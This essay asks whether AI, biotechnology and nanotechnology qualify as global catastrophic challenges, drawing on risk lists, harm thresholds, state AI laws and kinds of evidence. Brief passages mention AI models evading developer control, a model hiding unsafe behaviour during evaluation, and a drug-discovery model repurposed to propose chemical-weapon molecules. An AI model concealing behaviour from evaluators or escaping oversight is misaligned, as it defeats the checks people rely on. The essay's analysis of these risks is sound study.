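# Do AI, Biotechnology and Nanotechnology Qualify as Global Catastrophic Challenges? Criteria, Evidence and Judgement

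## What is being asked, and how these technologies came to be listed

A global catastrophic risk is the possibility of an event or process that would seriously harm a large part of humanity across several continents. Nuclear war and a large asteroid impact are familiar examples. Foundations, governments and researchers keep lists of such risks, and they disagree about whether technologies that are still developing belong on them.

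The disagreement shows in the Global Challenges Foundation's own lists. The foundation, which the financial analyst László Szombatfalvy set up in Stockholm in 2012, published a list of twelve threats to civilisation in 2015 that included synthetic biology, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence (AI) as "emerging" risks. Its *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) features five risks: climate change, ecological collapse, weapons of mass destruction, AI in military decision-making, and near-Earth asteroids. Of the three technologies, only AI still has a chapter, which is limited to its use in military decisions.

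Pamlin and Armstrong (2015), whose *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* set out the original list, complained that people used "global catastrophic risk" for anything from a few thousand deaths to the end of civilisation. The definition above is narrower but still covers a wide range. The most extreme cases are existential risks, which threaten human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A disaster that killed a billion people and left the rest able to rebuild would be catastrophic but not existential.

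A global catastrophic challenge is a global catastrophic risk that is serious enough, and requires enough international cooperation to address, to belong on a short list of threats to humanity. An emerging technology is one whose capabilities and uses are still developing fast, so past experience is a weak guide to its effects. The question is whether AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology count as global catastrophic challenges as of December 2026.

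### How the 2015 list was made

Dennis Pamlin worked for the foundation and Stuart Armstrong for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. They wanted to list threats with what they called infinite impact, meaning that civilisation collapses into great suffering and never recovers, or all human life ends. They did not think any of the twelve threats was likely to cause this directly. A threat qualified if it could push societies past a point after which such an outcome might follow, and they tentatively set that point at the quick death of two billion people.

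The search for candidates began with a literature review led by Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. The reviewers gathered 178 books and reports and picked out 40 that surveyed several threats. They could obtain 22 of these, and added ten annual reports by the World Economic Forum, which they counted as one. Then they recorded which of 34 threats each survey mentioned. Climate change came first with 21 mentions, followed by nuclear war with 18 and pandemics with 17. Genetic engineering and nanotechnology had 13 each, and AI had 11.

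A threat stayed on the list only if some of the literature indicated a possible infinite impact and human action could change its probability or effects. Pamlin and Armstrong then compared the list with the priorities of 19 organisations that worked on several global threats. Thirteen of these worked on climate change, thirteen on nuclear war, seven on nanotechnology and five on AI. Two workshops reviewed the list in January 2014, one with risk experts in Oxford and one with people from the financial sector in London. The participants removed nothing and added global system collapse, a breakdown of the world's economic and political order, although there was little research on its possible impact.

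This procedure was good at finding threats but rather poor at excluding them. The reviewers coded generously, so a passage about nuclear weapons in general counted as a mention of nuclear war. The numbers therefore measure how much attention a threat had received. The thirteen mentions of nanotechnology show that many people who wrote about global threats thought it worth discussing, though some of them had probably read each other's work.

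Pamlin and Armstrong did reject candidates, on three grounds:

- **Limited impact.** Tsunamis and chemical pollution can do great local damage without approaching the scale they had in mind.
- **No effective countermeasures.** A nearby gamma-ray burst, an enormous explosion in space, might kill everyone, but nobody could do anything about it.
- **Overlap with another entry.** Population growth, for instance, worsens climate change and ecological damage, and they saw no direct large-scale harm from it alone.

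Cyberwarfare failed on the first and last of these grounds. It had never caused mass casualties, they argued, and was unlikely to do so directly, so they treated it as part of warfare in general. Oddly, the rule about countermeasures means that a threat could be left off the list because it was too deadly to prevent.

Pamlin and Armstrong sorted the twelve remaining risks into four groups. Climate change, nuclear war, pandemics, ecological catastrophe and system collapse were "current" risks. Asteroids and supervolcanoes were "exogenic", meaning that people cannot affect whether they happen. Bad global governance formed its own group. The emerging group contained synthetic biology, nanotechnology, AI and a catch-all for unknown consequences. They listed the three technologies based on a forecast, writing that science and technology in this group were not yet advanced enough to pose a severe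 threat but probably soon would be.

### From twelve threats to five

The foundation's annual series began the next year with *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, a report by researchers at two Oxford-linked groups. Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues (2016) set out to define particular risks, estimate their likelihood and show how they relate to each other. The science news site IFLScience reported that they separated dangers that could strike at any time from ones that were unlikely then but might grow. According to the bioethics site BioEdge, engineered pandemics were among the most serious and likely threats of the following five years, while AI might cause massive disruption "in the longer run". The list that Gizmodo printed also included geoengineering, the deliberate large-scale alteration of the climate, but not nanotechnology.

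The summary in PreventionWeb's *Global catastrophic risks 2017* (2017) shows that AI had moved to one of three closing articles on the state of research, after the chapters on climate change, ecological collapse, pandemics, asteroids and volcanoes.

Nanotechnology reappeared briefly a year later in the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2018* (2018), which selected ten key risks and grouped AI, nanotechnology, geoengineering and unknown risks as emerging. The report justified including emerging risks on the grounds that nobody a century earlier had heard of climate change or nuclear weapons as dangers, and that a late response had made climate change much worse. AI and geoengineering received their own chapters, but nanotechnology did not.

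Synthetic biology did not have a chapter either, though the editors came close to explaining why. They wrote that the boundaries between risks sometimes blur, and that synthetic biology could be presented as a separate risk, as an extra factor in biological warfare, or as a possible cause of engineered pandemics. They discussed it under biological warfare, so it remained in the report but no longer had its own heading.

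AI was the only emerging technology with a chapter in the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2020* (2020). *Global Catastrophic Risks 2021* (2021) also had a short essay on mature nanotechnology, alongside pieces on black holes and quantum computing. In *Global Catastrophic Risks 2022* (2022), AI was the only item under "emerging risks". The editors had kept the 2018 paragraph almost word for word but removed the other technologies' names, so the plural "those technologies" now referred only to AI. As in 2018, they stated that historical evidence and scientific data had guided their selection, but they did not say why they had removed nanotechnology and geoengineering.

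Two years later, the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2024* (2024) dropped AI too. Its editors "chose to focus" on three of the most significant threats of the day: climate change, ecological collapse and weapons of mass destruction. The foundation released the five-risk edition, its report for 2026, in December 2025. In *Forward*, the introduction to that report, Orback (2026) called its five subjects "today's most threatening" global catastrophic risks but did not explain how the foundation had picked them.

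A risk's absence from the shorter lists does not mean that the Global Challenges Foundation has dismissed it. Pandemics are missing from the 2024 and 2026 lists, but hardly anyone would conclude, only a few years after COVID-19, that the foundation thinks them harmless. Asteroids were dropped in 2024 and restored in 2026, although the rate at which they strike the Earth had not changed. The foundation's general web page, *Global Catastrophic Risks*, still gives both pandemics and "emerging technologies such as artificial intelligence" as pressing examples. Biotechnology is also still covered in the 2026 report. In the chapter on weapons of mass destruction, the foundation warns that wider access to dual-use tools, which have both peaceful and harmful uses, raises the risk of mistakes and deliberate misuse.

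Nanotechnology has no chapter in the 2022, 2024 or 2026 editions and is not among the examples on the general page. This is some evidence that the editors came to think it less pressing, though they never said so.

Other organisations have chosen different technologies. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2025* (2025) has a section titled "Losing control of biotech?" in its chapter on the world of 2035. The Future of Humanity Institute's undated policy brief *Unprecedented Technological Risks* covers synthetic biology, geoengineering, distributed manufacturing and artificial general intelligence. These lists are not equally good evidence. Pamlin and Armstrong pointed out that the Forum's reports recorded perceptions. Respondents scored likelihood and impact from 1 to 4 and decided for themselves what the numbers meant.

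### The three technologies

Artificial intelligence is the ability of machines or software to do things that normally take intelligence, such as recognising patterns, using language or making plans. Most modern AI systems learn from large amounts of data instead of following rules written by a programmer, and they can behave unpredictably in situations unlike those they learned from. The term covers more than one danger. In 2015 Pamlin and Armstrong worried mainly about machines so intelligent that neither their makers nor any regulator could easily control them. They thought this risk unusual because extinction seemed more likely than some lesser disaster. The chapter in the 2026 report is about a more immediate fear, that systems which analyse intelligence and recommend actions to commanders could escalate a conflict through error and speed.

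Biotechnology is the use of living things, or parts of them, to make products and treat disease. Most of it has nothing to do with global catastrophe. People who compile lists of global catastrophic challenges are concerned with synthetic biology, which is the design and construction of biological systems for useful purposes, and with the genetic engineering of microbes. Pandemics already occur naturally, but synthetic biology could allow someone to design one. The most damaging product would be an engineered pathogen that attacked people or a crucial part of the ecosystem. Such a pathogen could come from a state's weapons programme, from terrorists, or from an accident in a legitimate laboratory.

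Nanotechnology usually means the manipulation of matter at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Pamlin and Armstrong meant something much more specific, atomically precise manufacturing, which would make products quickly and in quantity by controlling the position of atoms or molecules. Small groups might use it to make large arsenals, and Pamlin and Armstrong thought it especially important to know whether such groups could make nuclear bombs. They also mentioned a conjecture about self-replicating machines that consume the environment. Evidence about the nanotechnology in existing products is only weakly relevant to these possibilities.

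### Why new technologies are harder to judge

Researchers can study natural hazards through past events. Asteroids 5 kilometres or more across hit the Earth about once every twenty million years, and Pamlin and Armstrong considered asteroid impacts probably one of the best understood risks on their list. Astronomers can also estimate the risk from an individual asteroid. The Global Challenges Foundation recounts that the estimated chance of the asteroid 2024 YR4 hitting the Earth rose to 3.1 per cent after its discovery, then fell to 0.004 per cent by 24 February 2025. Further observations had narrowed down its orbit without changing it. Volcanoes are less predictable, but they leave deposits that geologists can date, and small eruptions give a rough test of how larger ones would cool the planet. The eruption of Pinatubo in 1991 cooled the planet's surface by an average of half a degree Celsius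 over three years.

An emerging technology offers very little of this. There is no long series of past cases to count, and the technology changes while people study it. Its effects also depend on choices, including those of attackers who look for weaknesses and governments that try to fix them. Expertise is also a problem, because the people who know most about a new field are often the people building it. Pamlin and Armstrong list the danger of relying on synthetic biologists to judge synthetic biology among the five main uncertainties about that field.

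Theory can sometimes substitute for a record of past events. During the Second World War, the physicist Edward Teller calculated that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end human life. Other physicists on the American bomb project checked his work and concluded in a document called LA-602 that he was wrong, though they still called further work highly desirable. They could reach this conclusion without a test because the question was about known physical processes. No comparable calculation shows what a terrorist group will attempt with a gene synthesiser or how a much more capable AI system will behave.

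None of this makes a new threat probable. The astronomer Martin Rees, writing for the Global Challenges Foundation in 2018, offered the maxim "The unfamiliar is not the same as the improbable". Just as importantly, he wanted experts to identify which feared technologies they could firmly dismiss as science fiction.

The usual way to compare such different threats is to multiply probability by severity:

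risk = probability × impact

If an event has a hypothetical one-in-a-hundred chance of killing a billion people, its expected toll is ten million deaths, the same as for an event certain to kill ten million. A threat can therefore deserve attention even if it will most likely never happen. But a frightening scenario is not enough to show that a threat deserves attention, because the expected toll of even a vast disaster may be very small if its probability is negligible.

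If the loss is infinite, the formula gives an infinite risk for any probability above zero, so a one-in-ten threat ranks level with a one-in-a-billion threat. Pamlin and Armstrong offered a finite substitute for readers who needed one. They assumed that humanity could last another 50 million years, with six billion people alive at a time and lives of 100 years, which makes three quadrillion future people. At $28 million a life, the loss comes to more than $80 sextillion (8 followed by 22 zeros). A habitable future of a billion years, which they also thought possible, would make the figure twenty times larger, so the answer depends mostly on a guess about the remote future. Multiplication alone will not produce a short list, because whoever draws one up must also decide how much harm is enough and how likely it has to be.

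## Choosing the criteria a threat must meet

The Global Challenges Foundation's *Components of Global Catastrophic Risks* lists five features of a global catastrophic risk. The foundation concedes that nobody has a precise definition that everyone accepts, but the five features make a good working test:

- **Severity.** The event threatens human lives, people's means of subsistence or the basic foundations of society.
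- **Scale.** It could affect many millions of people, or even billions.
- **Geographical reach.** It crosses borders and harms people on several continents.
- **Probability.** The harm has some chance of occurring. The foundation gives no minimum and says only that the chance of disaster is increasing for some of today's risks.
- **Need for global collaboration.** No single country can protect its citizens by acting alone.

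Severity and geographical reach are separate criteria, since a major earthquake can be severe without reaching far and a mild cold virus can spread to every continent. The need for collaboration is harder to apply. The foundation derives it from geographical reach, but one country with a good space programme might deflect an asteroid and protect everybody. Since asteroids are still on the foundation's 2026 list, it makes more sense to require only that most countries depend on others for protection.

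None of the five comes with a firm number, which leaves most of the hard choices still to make.

### How much harm is enough

*Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) points out that definitions of global catastrophe differ mainly in how severe the harm must be. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposed that a disaster costing 10 million lives or $10 trillion would count, and left a grey area below that, down to about 10,000 deaths. The Global Challenges Foundation mentions a much higher convention, under which an event must kill or seriously harm more than 10 per cent of humanity, or 820 million of the roughly 8.2 billion people alive. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives several million deaths as an example of catastrophe, and also accepts severe disruption of the social and political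 order.

The United States Congress set no numerical threshold for global catastrophic risk. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* (2022) defines it as the risk of events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". American states that regulate AI use far smaller figures, as the table shows.

| Who set the threshold | Minimum harm |
|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois, in their AI laws | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property losses above $1 billion, in one incident |
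| Bostrom and Ćirković, bottom of the grey area | About 10,000 deaths |
| Chin | For example, several million deaths, or severe disruption of the social and political order |
| Bostrom and Ćirković, clear cases | 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage |
| Global Challenges Foundation, as a convention | More than 10 per cent of humanity killed or seriously harmed (about 820 million people) |
| Pamlin and Armstrong, tentatively | Two billion rapid deaths |
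| U.S. Code | Significant harm or setback to civilisation at the global scale, with no number |

The same American statute defines "global catastrophic and existential threats" separately and more loosely. This definition covers threats that "with varying likelihood" may destroy critical infrastructure *or* significantly harm civilisation, so the long failure of one country's power grid might qualify. Congress listed the use and development of emerging technologies as an example, alongside nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids, but nobody had to show that any particular technology met a threshold.

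### Why a legal trigger is not enough

The state laws cover frontier models, which they define as general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under the State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute materially to the harm shown in the table. The model must also have done one of three things:

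- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack, or in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now has the same definition. An earlier version set the figure at 100 people, which some accounts still quote. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that aligned the act with California's. Illinois followed with a definition that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls "virtually identical". The amended New York act and the Illinois law take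 effect on 1 January 2027. Federal officials have tried to override state AI laws, but none of the main attempts up to 29 November was a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

Fifty-one serious injuries would meet the trigger even if nobody died. Bostrom and Ćirković's figure of 10 million deaths is 200,000 times the states' figure of 50, and 10 per cent of humanity is about 16 million times 50.

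The low figure is sensible given what the laws require. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Large developers must publish their safety procedures, and developers must report critical incidents to officials, normally within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. These duties are a small burden compared with a catastrophe, so legislators have good reason to impose them long before one appears close.

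Suppose someone used an AI model to plan a chemical attack that killed 60 people in one city. The death toll would exceed the legal figure, but the attack would fail the foundation's test on scale and geographical reach, and the country's own police and hospitals could respond to it.

A global catastrophe could also fall outside the legal definition. The definition exempts all lawful federal government activity, so it would not cover an AI error that led lawful military operations to escalate into nuclear war. It also excludes damage that builds up gradually, because the harm must come from a single incident.

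The triggers can still be useful warnings, particularly in biology. A model that could help someone infect 51 people with a contagious pathogen might well help them infect far more, because the pathogen would spread on its own. A billion-dollar theft gives much less reason to expect a global disaster.

### Two pandemics as a test

Whether COVID-19 meets Bostrom and Ćirković's threshold of 10 million deaths depends on how deaths are counted. The World Health Organization has recorded about seven million confirmed deaths, but it estimated about 14.9 million excess deaths, or deaths beyond the number that would normally have occurred, for 2020 and 2021 alone. Excess deaths are the better measure of a pandemic's toll because they include people who died of the disease without a test and people who died because hospitals were full. The pandemic also seems to have passed the alternative threshold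 of $10 trillion. In January 2022 the International Monetary Fund projected that the world would lose about $13.8 trillion of output by the end of 2024.

Even the higher count of COVID-19 deaths, 14.9 million, is only about 0.2 per cent of humanity, far below the 10 per cent threshold. However, the foundation's convention also includes people who are "seriously" harmed, and it does not define serious harm. COVID-19 could probably meet the threshold if lost income or schooling counted.

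The 1918 influenza pandemic was proportionally much worse. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites estimates from 17.4 million to 100 million deaths, or 1 to 5 per cent of the world's population. All of these estimates exceed 10 million deaths but fall short of 10 per cent of humanity. At the same death rates, a pandemic today would kill between 82 million and 410 million people.

A test that excludes the 1918 influenza is too strict for a list of threats to humanity. It therefore seems best to set the minimum at 10 million deaths, spread over several continents, and to use 10 per cent of humanity as a higher threshold for the gravest threats. This favours emerging technologies somewhat, because the minimum is 82 times lower than the higher threshold. But the same minimum applies to pandemics, which almost everybody agrees belong on the list.

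### Three meanings of "currently qualifies"

Even people who agree on a threshold may disagree about what it means for a technology to meet it now. There are three readings:

- **Actual harm:** the technology has already caused harm at the chosen scale.
- **Present capacity:** the technology as it exists today could cause harm at that scale.
- **Foreseeable capacity:** the technology is likely enough to gain that ability within a stated period.

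Whether nuclear weapons qualify depends on whether the test is actual harm, present capacity or foreseeable capacity. The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed perhaps 200,000 people at most, far fewer than 10 million, so nuclear weapons do not qualify on actual harm. They qualify on present capacity. The world had about 12,500 warheads in 2023, and ÓhÉigeartaigh cites modelling by Xia and colleagues in which a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than two billion people, and one between Russia and the United States more than five billion. In these scenarios, smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight for years and crops fail. Reisner and colleagues predicted less soot and a milder outcome, so the size of the famine is in dispute. In 1940, before anybody had built a bomb, nuclear weapons could have qualified only on foreseeable capacity.

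A threat should not need to have caused actual harm to qualify, because a list of past disasters would be a poor guide to prevention. If actual harm were required, the foundation would also have to remove asteroids from its list, since none has killed people on this scale in recorded history. Actual harm is still strong evidence when it exists.

Much of the disagreement about emerging technologies comes from confusing these readings. A sceptic might say that AI has never caused a global catastrophe, which is a claim about actual harm. A critic might answer that future systems could escape human control, which is a claim about foreseeable capacity. Both could be right, but neither has addressed whether today's systems could kill 10 million people.

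Some disagreements remain even when people use the same reading. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that many leading technologists signed a 2023 statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI, while many research leaders think extinction from AI is highly unlikely. Both groups are talking about what AI may become but expect different things.

Anyone who judges a threat by present capacity must also decide whether to take defences into account. *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) breaks a global catastrophe into three components: damage to a critical system such as the food supply, a mechanism that spreads the damage around the world, and a failure to prevent or limit it. On this account, a technology qualifies only if it can both start a disaster and overcome the defences that people would really use against it. A vaccine that exists only on paper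 should not count as a defence, and neither should a safety feature that an attacker can easily remove.

"Currently" most naturally refers to present capacity. But governments can take many years to agree on a treaty or build a vaccine factory, so waiting for present capacity may leave them too little time. Separate answers for present and foreseeable capacity are useful, as long as nobody presents a "yes" on foreseeable capacity as a "yes" on present capacity.

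### How soon and how likely

Foreseeable capacity means little without a period. If an event has the same probability *p* every year, and each year is independent of the others, the chance that it happens at least once in *n* years is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A threat with a hypothetical annual probability of one in a thousand has about a 1 per cent chance of occurring within ten years and a 9.5 per cent chance within a century. Two people who agree on the annual probability can therefore quote figures that differ almost tenfold because they are measuring over different periods.

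The formula works fairly well for asteroids, whose rate of impact hardly changes, but badly for a technology whose abilities may double in a year or whose makers may find a good defence. A forecast for 2126 would be mostly guesswork. Ten years is a reasonable default because it is long enough for governments to prepare and short enough for later readers to check the forecast. Congress chose a similar interval when it ordered the Secretary of Homeland Security to report on global catastrophic risk within a year and then every ten years. A ten-year period could exclude a slow-moving technology that will be extremely dangerous in thirty years, but governments can correct for this if they reassess the technology later.

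A minimum probability is harder to choose. A fixed minimum, such as 1 per cent over ten years, would treat a disaster that killed 10 million people the same as one that killed half of humanity. A fairer method is to lower the minimum as severity increases, for example by requiring an expected toll of at least 100,000 deaths per decade. The minimum probability would then be

minimum probability = 100,000 ÷ number of deaths

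A disaster that killed 10 million people would need a 1 per cent chance per decade, while one that killed 820 million would need a chance of only about 1 in 8,200.

Asteroids do badly when tested against this rule. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that an asteroid more than a kilometre across has a 1 in 120,000 chance of hitting the Earth in the next century, or about 1 in 1.2 million per decade. Even if such an impact killed everyone, the expected toll would be under 7,000 deaths per decade. Smaller asteroids would add to this toll, since they strike more often and Seth Baum has suggested treating any more than 100 metres across as potentially catastrophic. Still, the foundation evidently includes asteroids for reasons other than expected deaths, such as the permanence of extinction or astronomers' ability to do something about them.

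A probability threshold of 1 per cent per decade for 10 million deaths, and correspondingly lower for worse outcomes, is best treated as a rough guide. It is strict enough to exclude scenarios that are merely conceivable. It should not decide close cases, because nobody can estimate the probabilities for an emerging technology to within a factor of two, or often even a factor of ten.

### When a technology makes another threat worse

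A risk amplifier makes another threat, such as war or a pandemic, more likely or more severe. Whether amplifiers count matters greatly for AI. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes three ways AI might contribute to a global catastrophe. It could make warfare more destructive or help a conflict escalate, it could speed up other dangerous sciences such as biology, or people could lose control of a very capable system. AI itself is the main source of danger only in the last case.

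The lists are inconsistent about this. Pamlin and Armstrong treated cyberwarfare as part of warfare in general, but the foundation's 2026 report gives AI in military decision-making its own chapter, although nuclear or other weapons would cause most of the deaths.

One way to judge an amplifier is by the risk it adds:

added risk = (probability with the technology − probability without it) × impact

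Suppose, for illustration, that the annual chance of a nuclear war that would kill two billion people is 1 per cent, and that hasty use of AI raises it to 1.1 per cent. That increase adds two million expected deaths per year. An amplifier can therefore be more important than many threats that kill directly. The formula also covers technologies that make a disaster worse without making it more likely, if the disaster's impacts with and without the technology are entered separately. A total must count the added deaths only once, under either nuclear war or AI.

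Added risk alone is too broad a criterion, though. Avin and colleagues point out that a modern pandemic can spread through airports. Air travel therefore makes nearly every pandemic worse, but nobody calls aviation a global catastrophic challenge. Public health officials already deal with travel as part of their response to pandemics. An amplifier deserves a separate entry only if it both adds enough risk and needs measures that people working on the original threat would probably not take. AI in nuclear command could meet the second condition, because a treaty that reduced warheads would help but would not settle how much a commander should rely on a machine's advice.

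The connection also has to be reasonably direct. Chin distinguishes first-order effects from second-order ones, which follow from an earlier effect. In Chin's example, automation causes mass unemployment, which leads to political instability and the breakdown of society. This could happen, but it also depends on welfare policy, elections and many other factors. If every indirect cause of instability counted as a global catastrophic challenge, most economic policy would qualify.

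### How a "net new" rule changes the answer

AI developers face a similar question when they decide which dangers to test their models for. A four-part test that often comes up in this context belongs to Meta, the company that owns Facebook. Meta (2025) set it out in the first version of its safety framework, and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the second version, keeps all four parts. A risk must be:

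- **plausible**, with an identifiable causal pathway and at least one scenario that testers can simulate;
- **catastrophic**, with large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible effects;
- **net new**, meaning that nobody could bring about the outcome as described, at that scale, by that kind of attacker or at that cost, with what is already available;
- **instantaneous or irremediable**, so that people feel the effects at once or have no feasible way to repair them.

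The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from an industry body of AI developers called the Frontier Model Forum, also refers to large-scale harm, a credible pathway, and effects that could be instantaneous or irreversible.

The "net new" rule has the most surprising results. Nuclear war fails it because the weapons already exist. An engineered pandemic may pass or fail depending on the attacker. Leading states ran major biological weapons programmes in the past, so a dangerous pathogen held by a state might not be new, but the same pathogen held by three people with a small budget would be new. Amplifiers tend to fail unless their effect can be described as a change in the attacker, the scale or the cost.

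Meta has also changed what it compares a model with, from "existing tools and resources" in 2025 to existing tools and resources *without* access to general-purpose AI in the second version. Suppose one company releases a model that can guide a novice through making a weapon, and another company releases a similarly capable model a year later. Under the 2025 wording, the later model adds nothing new, because the earlier one is now an existing tool. After enough such releases, the danger could become very large while each new model passed as harmless. The newer wording prevents this. California and New York use much the same comparison, since they exclude information that is publicly available from a source "other than a foundation model".

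The "net new" rule makes sense for a developer such as Meta, which needs to know about uplift, the increase in a person's ability to do harm that a technology gives them. A company cannot reduce dangers that would be just as great without its product. A foundation choosing threats to humanity cares about the total danger, old and new, so it has no reason to leave out nuclear war. The rule is still useful when the candidate threat is a technology, because a disaster that would be just as likely and just as bad without AI should not count against AI.

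The other parts of the test do not transfer well either. Climate change builds up over decades, so it might fail the fourth part. Meta acknowledges that gradual or partly repairable harms are still serious, and handles them through other processes. Requiring a scenario that testers can simulate could also exclude a danger only because nobody has worked out how to test for it.

Meta sets no numerical threshold for "catastrophic". Its cyberattack scenarios include the theft of one company's most important secrets, which would fall far short of a global catastrophe. For loss of control, the second version treats the failure to evaluate or monitor an AI system as the outcome to prevent, and assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually follow. That may be prudent, but Meta has not shown that the harm would be that large.

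This kind of vagueness is common in the industry. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would tolerate, and the thresholds often used words like "severe" without a measurable condition.

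In the first version of its framework, Meta stated that the catastrophic outcomes it listed did not reflect what its models could do at the time. In the second, it says only that they "need not" do so. Under both versions, Meta can list a danger solely because a future model could foreseeably cause it, so its inclusion does not show that an existing model could.

### Are global challenges a product of politics?

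Some scholars would object to this whole exercise. In *What is a global challenge?*, Isakova, Neuwinger and colleagues argue that global challenges are not simply there to be discovered. They take a constructivist approach, meaning they study how people create social categories. They draw on the sociologist Herbert Blumer, who argued in the 1970s that a social problem does not just reflect objective conditions, and that society may not recognise a problem even when conditions worsen.

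They describe four ways that political actors turn an issue into a global challenge: presenting it as everybody's concern, linking it to issues that people used to treat separately, raising a local or national problem to the global level, or insisting that it needs immediate action. They also suspect that the language of global challenges serves Western leaders, who can use it to present a severe crisis as something that the existing powers will solve with familiar tools.

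These techniques are easy to find in the debate about emerging technologies. The one-sentence 2023 statement on AI called on the whole world to treat the risk of extinction as a priority, as it does pandemics and nuclear war. This presented AI as everyone's concern and linked it to two threats that people already feared. The foundation's lists also give the constructivists some support, since the foundation dropped asteroids and later restored them although the physical danger had not changed.

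But that example also shows the objection's limits. Framing can explain why people pay attention to a hazard, but it does not determine how large the hazard is. The 1918 influenza killed tens of millions of people whether or not anybody called it a global challenge. A new pathogen's death toll would depend on how easily it spreads, how often it is fatal and how well people can defend themselves.

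The objection is stronger where the criteria involve a choice. The minimum of 10 million deaths is a judgement, and people with different political views may disagree about whether a problem needs global collaboration or could be left to individual countries. Framing can also indirectly affect how dangerous a technology actually is. If a political argument convinces governments that whoever leads in AI will win the next war, they may deploy it faster and with less testing, which would make an accident more likely.

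## Grading the evidence for a threat

A threshold of 10 million deaths is useful only if people can tell whether a threat could reach it. Six kinds of evidence help with this: records of past events, precursors, tests of ability, controlled trials, physical or causal models, and expert judgement. But each helps answer a narrower question than whether a technology could cause a global catastrophe.

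### What each kind of evidence can establish

A record of past events is a good guide to how often a hazard will strike, as long as its causes stay the same. The record of supereruptions, volcanic eruptions that throw out about 1,000 cubic kilometres of material, is good in some respects and poor in others. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a study from the American research organisation RAND, puts their frequency at about one every 15,000 years. One estimate it cites is 17,000 years, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5,200 to 48,000.

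The death toll is much less certain, because humans have lived through very few supereruptions. Willis and colleagues expect hundreds of millions to billions of deaths, mainly from lost food supplies, but they have low confidence in that range because so little peer-reviewed work covers it. A hazard that occurs once every 15,000 years has a chance of about 1 in 1,500 per decade. By the rough standard of 100,000 expected deaths per decade, it would have to kill 150 million people to qualify. A supereruption would probably kill that many, but the geological record alone is not enough to establish this.

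A precursor is a smaller event or an observed ability that should appear before a catastrophe if the feared mechanism is real. In 2012, a fault in new trading software cost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in one day, which Willis and colleagues treat as a cautionary tale about letting AI make fast financial decisions. The loss is good evidence that automated errors can do damage very quickly, but poor evidence that such an error could wreck the world economy, since it was less than 1/20,000 of Bostrom and Ćirković's $10 trillion threshold. The absence of a precursor can also count against a threat, but only if the precursor should appear before the catastrophe.

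A test of ability shows what a technology can do under the testers' conditions. Willis and colleagues describe an experiment, published in 2022, in which Fabio Urbina and colleagues changed the goal of an AI drug-discovery model so that it favoured toxic molecules. The model generated new candidates for chemical weapons, and the researchers thought others could repeat the exercise fairly easily with free software. But an attacker would still have to synthesise one of the molecules, which the experiment did not test.

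Tests that fail to reveal a threat are hard to interpret too. The testers may have lacked skill or time, and Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, warns that an advanced model might hide unsafe behaviour during an evaluation. Navaie adds that the possible inputs to a general-purpose AI system are effectively unlimited, so no finite set of tests can prove it safe. Even a simple device that passes 1,000 independent trials without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95 per cent confidence. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure, all under realistic conditions.

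Test results are more trustworthy when somebody else has checked them, but such checks seem to be rare in AI safety research. In a pilot study of ten papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external team's attempt to break its central claim. The sample is so small that the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 27.8 per cent, and only one person coded the papers.

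Researchers can measure uplift with controlled trials. They randomly assign participants to work with or without a technology, then compare how well the two groups do. A large difference is probably due to the technology, so this is the most direct way to find out whether a danger is "net new". Researchers have run such trials on AI and biology, but small trials easily miss rare successes. Suppose that one novice in 1,000 could complete a dangerous task without AI and one in 100 could do it with AI. In a trial with 50 people in each group, the most likely result is that nobody succeeds in either, and the researchers would see no sign of a tenfold increase. They could measure progress on easier steps instead, but they would then have to assume that doing better on those steps means doing better on the whole task.

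A physical or causal model uses an understanding of how things work to predict what would happen. It is the only kind of evidence that can show that a feared event is impossible, and it can cover events that have never occurred. However, modellers who leave out an important mechanism may get a wrong answer without noticing. Competent modellers can also disagree about a mechanism they all include, as they do about how much soot a nuclear war would produce.

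Surveys and forecasts are common in debates about AI because experts can combine all the other kinds of evidence and fill in gaps. But an expert's probability is not a new observation. In *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, Pamlin and Armstrong called their probabilities "placeholder estimates". They planned to improve these estimates with structured questioning of experts, simulations, and fault trees (diagrams of the smaller failures that must combine to cause a large one).

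### A catastrophe as a chain of events

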